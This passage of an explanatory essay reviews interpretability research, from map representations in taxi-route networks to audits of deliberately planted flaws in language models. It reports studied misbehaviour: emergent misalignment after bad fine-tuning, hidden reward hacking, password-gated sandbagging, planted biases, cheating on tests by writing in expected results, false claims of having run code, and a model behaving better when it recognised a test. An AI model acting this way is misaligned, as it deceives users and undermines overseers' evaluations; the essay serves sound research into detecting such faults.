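| Fatal slip | 25% | A wrong intersection with a partly overlapping feature becomes the strongest | 80% |
| Silent slip | 24% | The right intersection is strongest, but wrong ones still promote their own exits | 90% |
| Full corruption | 29% | The signal is so weak that an almost unrelated intersection wins | 63% |
| Give-up slip | 16% | A feature that promotes stopping is active and the noise is high | 74% |

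Nearly all the remaining illegal moves happened by chance, because the network picks its moves partly at random. Strengthening the true signal instead removed 75% of the illegal-move probability in cases of full corruption and 56% in fatal slips. Deleting only the strongest wrong intersection removed 34% and 55%, respectively. Random edits of the same size did far less, removing at most 9% on rides with forced detours, where the same four failures occurred.

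In a further experiment, Beckmann and colleagues added the correct position to the activations after every move. The share of test rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success under detours rose from 63% to 72% (Vafa and colleagues had reported 51%, with a standard error of 5 points), and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. These results support the diagnosis, but the method couldn't be used in a product, because the experimenters worked out the correct position from the real map. More than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so a weak signal at that layer can't be the only cause.

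The compression test did not measure what its designers intended. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which had failed the test, and found that the network had correctly represented both routes in every pair as ending at the same intersection. The failures arose in the continuations from that intersection. A pair fails if the network gives too low a probability to any move in any continuation, and thirty continuations of 85 moves each, a typical length when the destination is far away, contain 2,550 moves. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and only moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

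### A wrong diagnosis of a real fault

The behavioural tests thus led to the wrong explanation for this network. Even the control with random mistakes didn't prevent this, probably because the network's mistakes aren't random. They tend to be moves that would be legal at some other intersection, and such systematic errors can distort a reconstructed map more than the same number of random ones.

The network was still unreliable. It made an illegal move on 8.5% of the long test rides and on about a quarter of those with detours. An excellent internal map does not make such errors less harmful to a passenger. This is the second of the four routes to failure, in which the network represents something correctly but uses it unreliably.

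Vafa and colleagues could also reply that they define recovering a map by the routes a network allows, not by its internal representations. The network must allow exactly the routes that the map allows, so one that makes illegal moves hasn't recovered the map. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "recovering a map" means. But calling the network's map incoherent suggests remedies such as teaching it the streets again, even though its knowledge of the streets wasn't the problem.

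The correction does not extend to all three networks. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to the two trained on shortest routes and could reliably read the current intersection for only 13% and 17% of intersections. Street probes were right 24% and 12% of the time. Another type of probe read positions from the shortest-path network with 92% accuracy, but editing the activations along its directions changed the next move as intended only about a fifth of the time. The original conclusion may well be right for these two networks, but "no map" would be too simple a description, because both had developed a goal compass.

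A correct diagnosis predicts where errors will occur, so someone running this system could refuse long trips or add more of them to the training data. (Beckmann and colleagues suggest the latter but did not try it.) However, an engineer could have discovered that long trips fail more often without examining the network's internals, by plotting errors against distance. The internal analysis added the reason for the failures and a way to test it. It also showed that driving can improve without a better map. A narrower network with a similarly readable map kept 96.7% of the long test rides legal, against 91.5% for the larger one. The narrower network had trained on about six times as much text, counting repeats, which may account for some of the difference.

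### Two networks that draw the same skull

The taxi network made mistakes despite having a good map. Conversely, at least at small scale, a network can give the right output for every input even though its internals are disorganized.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies small networks that draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs that pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole image. Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor picked favourites from 15 images, and the site generated mutated offspring from them. Over many generations, one line of descent produced a picture of a skull.

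Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull in the conventional way, and the two networks' pictures look identical.

Each neuron's activations also form a picture, because the only inputs are pixel positions. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes and the mouth. The trained network shows no such symmetry until its final layer, and its earlier neurons show a patchwork of patterns that mostly don't resemble a skull.

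The two networks also responded differently when Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, every such change distorted the image in a meaningless way. The researchers chose the printed examples to show both networks at their best, but they also published the full set.

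From this they propose the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if the network stores one concept, such as the shape shared by both halves of a face, as several disconnected copies. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect one another. The hypothesis is that conventional training towards a fixed goal tends to produce both, and may do so in large models as well.

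Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network looks disordered only because people inspect single neurons, when its real features are mixtures of neurons. They plotted the activations along other directions and changed the weights in random combinations. The trained network still looked disordered, while the evolved network's skull still varied in sensible ways.

Extending the result to large models is much harder to justify. The trained network had only one skull to draw, so storing the two halves separately did no harm. A network that had to draw a million different faces would benefit much more from representing symmetry once. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that more data might unify the representation, but they leave that experiment to others. The evolved skull was also unusual because people guided its evolution, and they tend to like symmetry and had selected for it long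 before a skull appeared. Evolution alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, since in earlier work that Kumar and colleagues cite, the same evolutionary algorithm produced more bloated networks when researchers gave it a fixed picture to match.

Kumar and colleagues' evidence from large models is at best suggestive. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, got a sum right in all three attempts when the objects were pencils, pens and erasers, but got the same sum wrong in all three when they were chickens, ducks and geese. It seems to have used two separate procedures for counting. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that the fracture might still be there, hidden by better coverage of the training data, and their skull experiment shows that this is possible. But then correct answers can't count against the hypothesis, and only examining the model's internals could settle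 it.

Fracture also isn't harmful in itself. Unlike D'Amour's underspecified networks, the trained skull network has no input on which it does worse. Fracture would become dangerous when someone retrains the network for a new task or gives it inputs that training didn't cover. The skull network has no inputs outside its training, so the experiment couldn't test whether a fractured network performs worse on them.

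### Orbits without Newton

Planetary motion is another case where the underlying law is known. Johannes Kepler described the shapes of orbits well enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained those shapes with a force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that can predict planets' positions, as Kepler did, has also learned Newton's law.

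Researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets circling a sun. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. (An R² of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.) They then trained it a little further, on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and had it predict the rest. Its predictions were poor, although a few examples should have been enough if the network already worked with forces in some form.

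Next, Vafa and colleagues trained the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force in 10,000 solar systems, and had a program search for the formula that best matched the network's predictions. Across five samples of simulated systems, the program returned five different formulas. None was Newton's, and one depended only on the mass of a single body. A comparison model given the true masses, distances and velocities yielded the correct law every time. The researchers conclude that the network behaves as if it had a separate rule of thumb for each sample.

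This test also examines a network's behavior rather than its internals. Vafa and colleagues chose it partly because large networks are hard to understand internally, and partly because what researchers find inside a network may not reflect what it does with new data. Given the Manhattan case, it seems possible that the network had represented Newton's law all along and the extra training failed to use it.

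*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examined the published network and found that, in this case, the internals agreed with the behaviour. The original design had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own unrelated set of starting numbers, so the network had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. It learned this only partly. The best linear estimate of position from these numbers had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate positions, the network cannot compute the accurate distances that the law of gravity requires. However, the paper looked only for positions stored linearly, and a network that predicts so well presumably also has the information in some other form.

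They then used simpler simulated orbits, fed in the coordinates as plain numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. What the network represented now depended on how many past positions it could use. With the last 100 positions, a probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, the probe could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

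The Keplerian network made the better predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian one would do better in situations unlike its training data, but don't report testing this. So far, the orbit experiments show that accurate prediction doesn't require the correct law, but they don't show how much safer a network would be if it learned that law. Probes also recovered the force with an R² of 0.9 from a network that supposedly fits ellipses, so the probe results are not good evidence that the force is absent.

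### What carries over to deployed systems

All these studies depend on knowing in advance what the network should represent. Beckmann and colleagues could compute an average for each intersection because they had a list of intersections and knew where the taxi was at every step. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a probe requires its user to know what to look for. Nobody has a comparable list of everything a network might represent about chest X-rays, let alone about the subjects people discuss with a chatbot. The finding that a good representation can fail in use might well carry over to such systems, but the method that established it mostly doesn't.

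The worlds are also unusually simple. In the taxi networks' training data, Manhattan has a fixed number of positions, and each move from a position leads to exactly one other. Both papers list this as a limitation. A network trained only on directions has nothing else to represent, whereas a commercial language model has to store millions of unrelated things, which might make interference more or less common. One network trained on one city isn't enough to estimate how often interference occurs.

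Experiments on a small world can refute a general claim. The skull example shows that good scores don't guarantee good internals, and bad behaviour doesn't prove that the internals are bad either, so inferring one from the other needs a further argument. This applies to Vafa and colleagues' own test of commercial language models, which used puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole seating order, but when two sets of clues left exactly the same possibilities open, it treated further clues consistently only 21% of the time. This inconsistency is a good reason for caution in using GPT-4. But because the researchers could only send prompts and read the answers, the test can't show whether the model failed to represent the possible seatings or failed to use what it represented.

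In a larger network, researchers can at least know part of the correct answer in advance by planting a flaw on purpose. They then test whether anyone can find it.

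## Experiments with deliberately planted flaws

Researchers plant a flaw by fine-tuning a finished language model (training it further on a smaller set of examples) until it shows the flaw they want. They call the result a model organism, by analogy with the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports planting sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, with only about 20 examples.

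Because the researchers know what they planted, they can score other people's attempts to predict its effects, find it or repair it.

### Side effects of insecure code

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Nature* published a later version of their work in January 2026.

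*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether training a model on wrong answers in fields other than code could also make it misaligned. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and asked every copy 44 questions that might draw out bad behaviour. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Asked for ten quick ways to make money, a copy trained on wrong car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

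Fine-tuning on each set of wrong answers produced broad misbehaviour, but fine-tuning on correct answers in the same fields did not, so neither the subject nor fine-tuning as such was the cause. Subtly wrong answers, which are easy to miss when skimming training data, did slightly more damage than cartoonish ones. Misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, though for code it took three quarters.

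Most answers from such models are still unobjectionable. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice with 168 questions outside those fields, and found that 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of their answers, respectively, were misaligned. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports rates from about 17% to 35% across several models, and very few misaligned answers after fine-tuning on good data. These rates depend on the questions asked, so they are not estimates of how often misaligned answers would occur in ordinary use.

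### The features behind it

To find out why fine-tuning on insecure code led GPT-4o to suggest bank robbery, Wang and colleagues examined what had changed inside the model. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's activations and ran the model on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most and added each one's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it would start to misbehave. They also subtracted each direction from the misaligned models' activations.

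Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest responds in ordinary text to speech by morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others respond to sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o made it give harmful answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned copies suppressed such answers.

Wang and colleagues suggest the following explanation. A language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. If the fine-tuning data consists of bad advice, strengthening a character who gives bad advice makes that data more probable and so lowers the error. The model then also does the many other things that character does.

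Later work supports the idea that the cause exists before the harmful training starts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted persona directions before fine-tuning any misaligned model, then intervened on them and compared the effects with those of random directions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that activations before fine-tuning partly predicted how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards, so the side effect may be somewhat predictable now that people know to look for it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* sorted the features that changed most and found that the majority seemed unrelated to alignment, so the explanation is still incomplete.

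The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning answers were bad, while the model still gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions. This is one of the clearer cases in which looking inside a model revealed something that a behavioural test missed. But the researchers had identified the feature using models they already knew were misaligned. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, the persona features still came in the top 100. However, the researchers did not work out how an engineer would recognise the dangerous ones without knowing what misbehaviour to test for.

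Repairing the model took surprisingly little training. After 35 small steps on little more than a hundred examples of secure code, only 0.1% of the insecure-code model's answers were misaligned. After the same number of steps on correct health advice, the figure was 0.5%. The second repair was less complete, since that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. In a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour decreased but remained slightly above their level before the flaw was planted.

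Neither repair required anyone to understand the model's internals. An engineer who had never heard of persona features could have removed the harmful answers by retraining the model on good ones. Wang and colleagues warn that their result doesn't extend to misaligned behaviour in general, and the backdoors that Hubinger and colleagues planted in language models in 2024 persisted through safety training.

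### A preference passed on through numbers

In those experiments, a careful reader of the training data would at least have found bad code or bad advice. Cloud and colleagues described a case in 2025 where the data gives a reader no clue. They called it subliminal learning, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set it up as follows:

1. A "teacher" model receives a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, telling it that it loves cats.
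2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A filter throws out every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. A "student", which is a copy of the same model without the cat instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
5. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, and it now sometimes names cats much more often than before.

Developers often train one model on another's output, so an unwanted trait could spread from model to model without anyone seeing it in the data. The experiments mostly use harmless preferences for animals.

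Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting weights. They also proved that, under certain conditions, training a student on a teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's if both started with the same weights, so a student that learns to copy the teacher's numbers can also acquire its other traits.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared starting point makes a large difference but isn't strictly necessary. They used small models from the Pythia family, which comes in versions with different starting weights and differently ordered training data, and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did, and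 the median increase among those students was 35 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, 19% of students beat every control, far more than would be expected by chance, but with a median increase of only 0.8 points.

Researchers still don't know which property of the numbers carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced each number with one drawn at random, preserving only the teacher's overall number frequencies, and the Pythia students still picked up between 40% and 92% of the preference. Students from another model family, OLMo, picked up 5% to 36%. Even where frequencies carry most of the signal, a data inspector who noticed that some numbers came up too often would have no reason to connect them with cats.

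The trait is easier to see inside the teacher. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traced it to a single direction in the activations. Removing that direction while the teacher generated its numbers eliminated nearly all the effect. Adding it to a model with no instruction about animals made that model's numbers pass on the preference.

Nief and colleagues consider the phenomenon fragile. They found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, and not when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did observe transfer when they trained all the weights, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation. In the experiments by Nief and colleagues, the phenomenon also depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the prompt it had trained with, and in 13% without any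 prompt. This sensitivity makes a trait easy for testers to miss, because it can appear under one prompt and disappear under another.

### Auditors who don't know what they are looking for

In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model they had trained to pursue a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores answers) and to conceal this objective. Three of the four auditing teams found it, which shows that a concealed objective can be found, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate a detection rate. The game also included no harmless models, so it didn't measure how often the auditors would have wrongly flagged one.

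The UK's AI Security Institute did include harmless models in its game about sandbagging, which is when a model does worse on a test than it could (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). An evaluator who missed sandbagging might mistake a dangerous model for a weak one and pass it. The planting team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the input contained a password, which let the team prove that the ability was still there. The other three performed normally but had odd, harmless habits, such as switching languages.

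The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try out prompts and apply probes to the activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, catching one sandbagger, missing the other and wrongly accusing all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two out of five right, slightly worse than tossing a coin. The probes had correctly flagged one sandbagger, but they also raised false alarms, and the auditors struggled to judge which signals to trust.

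Removing the flaw was easier than detecting it. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved the harmless models as well, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. An evaluator who only wants to know how capable a model is could use this remedy without determining whether the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that models with a password may respond to such training more readily than models that sandbag for other reasons. They had one team of auditors and ten models, counting a practice game, and they do not claim to have measured a detection rate.

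### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat a game once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI agent instead. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. These included flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations that showed it and with documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to reveal its behaviour when asked, which made 56 models in all.

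The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The agent did best with tools in which another AI model wrote large numbers of varied prompts.

| What the agent could use | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
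| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts for the model to write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words the agent's tool supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus intervention on activations to promote honesty | 22.3% |

None of the first four rows involves the model's internals. Five internal tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the easiest models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and had the milder training against disclosure. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned the behaviour from conversations, and they lowered the rate by three to four percentage points on models with the stricter training.

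The results behind these averages varied widely between behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only in discussions of specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance, and 14 with a tool that describes activations in plain language. But with two of the prompt-writing tools, it succeeded in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. No internal tool helped the agent discover this, but having the model write the user's side of conversations exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

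Part of the problem was the agent rather than the tools. For a model that cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results, the sparse autoencoder found features about the format of programming contests. The agent did not follow up on them and asked generic questions about puzzles instead. A better investigator might get more out of the same evidence, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is far from the strongest model now available. On the other hand, the scoring was generous, since nine wrong guesses carried no penalty. The agent could also assume that there was something to find, while a real auditor must first decide whether anything is wrong.

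### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

A success rate on planted flaws is evidence about deployed models only if the planted flaws are about as hard to find as accidental ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, give a strong reason to doubt that they are. They ran random web text through models before and after fine-tuning and took the difference between their average activations at the first few words. Although the text was unrelated to the flaw, the difference often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, it translated into words such as "culinary".

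An AI agent with access to these differences identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. The best agent without access identified it for 39%, even though it could send ten times as many prompts. The method also revealed a preference for cats in a model fine-tuned only on numbers.

But the traces came from narrow training. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or none. When the researchers mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, the agent's average score no longer exceeded the mark for naming the general topic. This may partly explain the AuditBench results, since internal tools helped most on models trained on documents about the behaviour, and hardly at all on models whose training examples were half ordinary conversations. An auditor who took the 91% as a detection rate for faults in commercial models would be badly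 overconfident.

Careless planting can also make a flaw harder for interpretability tools to detect. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 published models with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original fine-tuning had damaged the models' ability to hold a conversation and made their written reasoning easy to tell from that of the unmodified model. The researchers planted the same rules again with a less damaging training method. The logit lens, a tool that translates activations from the middle of a network into words, tended to improve most on the models that had recovered most of their general ability. This is only a correlation, and it held for one tool out of nine, but it means that tests on planted flaws could either overstate or understate how well a tool works, and it isn't obvious in advance which.

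Taylor and colleagues point out that their planting team was trying to fool the auditors, as a dishonest developer would, so the planted flaws may be harder to find than accidental ones. They add that a model that reasons about its own sandbagging could be easier to catch if the reasoning shows up in its written output, or harder if the model adapts to the auditors.

Trying audit methods on flaws that nobody planted would settle the matter directly. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) made an early attempt at this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They train a small share of a model's adjustable weights on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. If the model already behaves that way in some situations, a small change should be enough to make it do so everywhere, while a model without the behaviour has to learn it from scratch. The share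 has to be right, because every model learns the behaviour if they train too many weights, and none does if they train too few.

The first test of the method used five pairs of models. In each pair, one model had a planted behaviour and the other did not. Ten standard questioning techniques couldn't tell the two models in a pair apart, but training 5% of the weights distinguished them in all five pairs. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from their original model.

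Kane and colleagues then studied two faults that had arisen without being planted. Google's Gemma 3 27B expresses distress after several turns of conversation, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. When they trained Qwen to make such claims by adjusting only 5% of the trainable weights, it made them at 64% of the rate it reached when all of those weights were trained. The figure was zero for lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier, large-scale search had not found in Qwen. Safety training may have made those two behaviours harder to learn, which weakens the comparison. The Gemma result is more convincing because Gemma also learned distress more readily than harmless habits such as answering in Greek, and two other models needed more trainable weights to learn distress.

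Two natural faults are too few to show whether planted faults are a fair substitute for natural ones. Kane and colleagues also have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit. An auditor using the method needs permission to train the model but does not need to understand its internals. She also needs examples of the suspected behaviour, so she has to think of a fault before she can test for it.

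## Measurements of how much of a network can be read

For most deployed networks, researchers measure how much of the network their tools account for. They can't score the tools against a known answer, because nobody has planted a flaw in these networks or knows the correct map of their internals.

| What researchers measure | How they do it | Why a good score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Replace a layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's version and see how much worse the network performs | The part that the autoencoder loses may include rare but important features |
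| Share of units with a working description | Describe a neuron or feature in words, then predict from the words alone when it will be active | The description may be correct but trivial |
| Prediction of interventions | State what changing an activation will do, then change it | The published cases may be the ones that worked |
| Performance against a simple baseline | Give the same job to a simpler method | The simpler method may need labelled examples that nobody has |

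Reconstruction is the easiest of these measures to overrate. Suppose a language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next word, is 3.0. The loss rises to 3.2 when an engineer replaces one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and to 10 when she replaces them with zeros. The autoencoder has preserved 97% of the layer's contribution (1 − 0.2/7), but the model may still be much less capable, because small increases in loss can correspond to large differences in ability. In 2024 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI built an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. When they ran GPT-4 on the reconstructed activations, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

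The unread part of a network could contain almost anything. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Olah as saying that a large fraction of what is in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

### High scores for untrained networks

A good measure should give a low score when there is nothing to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the usual measures for sparse autoencoders do this. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia language models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers, leaving networks that couldn't complete a sentence. They then trained autoencoders on both the trained and the random networks.

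They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, describe what each feature responded to. To test the descriptions, they showed Llama passages with certain words marked and asked it in which passages the marked words had actually activated the feature.

For the largest Pythia model, the descriptions scored about as well on the random networks as on the trained one, and the reconstruction measures were also broadly similar. The description scores dropped to near chance only in a control that gave a word a new random code each time it occurred, so that nothing in the network's input linked one occurrence of the word to another.

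Heap and colleagues don't claim to know why random networks do so well. One possibility is that language is already sparse, because any particular word is rare, and a random network largely preserves this sparsity. If a feature is active whenever the word "harbour" appears, the description "the word harbour" is correct and passes the test, even though the network has learned nothing about harbours.

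In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the random networks they still responded to only one word or a few. Autoencoders can therefore find learned structure, but the usual scores don't show whether they have. The scores did separate trained from random networks better in the smaller Pythia models. In earlier work on chess, autoencoders also extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A vendor who reports that most of a model's features have good descriptions should also report the score for a randomised copy of the model.

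### Simpler tools often do better

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared sparse autoencoders with ordinary probes for recognising harmful requests to a chatbot, including kinds of request missing from the probes' training data. A probe on the raw activations did this almost perfectly. Probes that could use only a few autoencoder features did worse, particularly on the unfamiliar requests. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

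AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published the same year, also tests steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its answers include a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any intervention on the activations. The best methods for detecting a concept included one of the simplest, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

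According to notes for the podcast episode *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, staff at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, found that autoencoder features sometimes did worse than probes, which are classifiers trained on raw activations, at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data. Reading activations is still useful for these tasks, since probes read them too. The online retailer Rakuten uses an interpretability-based detector in production to avoid passing on private data.

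These comparisons favour probes in one respect, because someone had already decided what to look for and collected labelled examples. Autoencoders are supposed to help with problems that nobody has thought of. The audits of planted flaws came closer to testing that, and in those audits the internal tools helped with some flaws but not others.

### Mechanisms that researchers have traced

Interventions provide the most convincing positive results. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked the model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that features for Texas were active while the model computed the answer, "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had identified the state first and then its capital. But the method gave them a satisfying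 insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Lindsey and colleagues traced these steps through a second network trained to imitate the first. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that the second network may often be unnecessary. They found that circuits made of neurons in a language model's MLP layers, which process each word's activations separately, were as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. An analyst could therefore trace a circuit in the model itself, without the errors that a substitute introduces.

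Anthropic also used internal evidence in its safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. During tests, the model sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested. Researchers suppressed its internal representations of that idea and ran tests again, and in some of them it misbehaved more often. This suggests that the model's good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test. Researchers could have suspected this from transcripts alone, but they couldn't have tested it in this way. But suppressing a representation can have side effects, so the change in behaviour isn't a clean measure of how the model would act in use.

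### The cat-and-car neuron

Sparse autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. A standard example was neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. In 2020 Olah, Nick Cammarata and others reported that it responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers took this as evidence that networks use one neuron to represent unrelated things.

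In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues had misread the neuron. He thinks it detects a V shape, which appears in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision on 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

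He claims that neurons group similar things together, although the similarity may be hard for a person to see. He calls the process recursive generalisation. In one language model, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated inputs. On his account, when a network has too few neurons, each one becomes coarser, so that one neuron covers many kinds of car. Under superposition, the neuron would instead respond to both cars and something unrelated.

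The best evidence for this comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost no neurons in the original network's last layer were interpretable. Cammarata retrained it at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural improvements that help deep layers learn. He now finds 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. If a shortage of neurons had made the original layer hard to interpret, the smallest versions should have been much harder to interpret.

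He makes these judgements himself, though, and a person who looks long enough at any set of pictures may find something they have in common. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) also reports progress on the original network with a different method, using sparse autoencoders to split some of its polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. That result fits superposition, but it may also fit Cammarata's view that the old architecture learned badly.

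### From 2% to 90%

Cammarata's most widely quoted figure comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba. Roughly 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two results are not directly comparable, as the newsletter thezvi warns.

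A pole is one end of a neuron's range. Neurons in Qwen can take large negative as well as large positive values, and the 90% counts the two ends separately. The small network that stored a sail, a muzzle and a wheel in two neurons shows how much difference this can make. Neither neuron has a single job, so by neurons the network scores 0%. But only one of its four poles, the low end of the first neuron, has two jobs (muzzle and wheel), so by poles it scores 75%, even though it stores everything in superposition. (The distinction hardly arose in 2023, because the neurons in the model studied then barely go below zero.)

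The standard for success also differed. In 2023, a language model wrote an explanation of each neuron, a model then predicted the neuron's activations from that explanation, and the score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations. The new estimate counts how many jobs a pole has. A neuron that is "mostly about the *Titanic*" has one main job, but that description may not be enough to predict how strongly the neuron will respond to a particular word.

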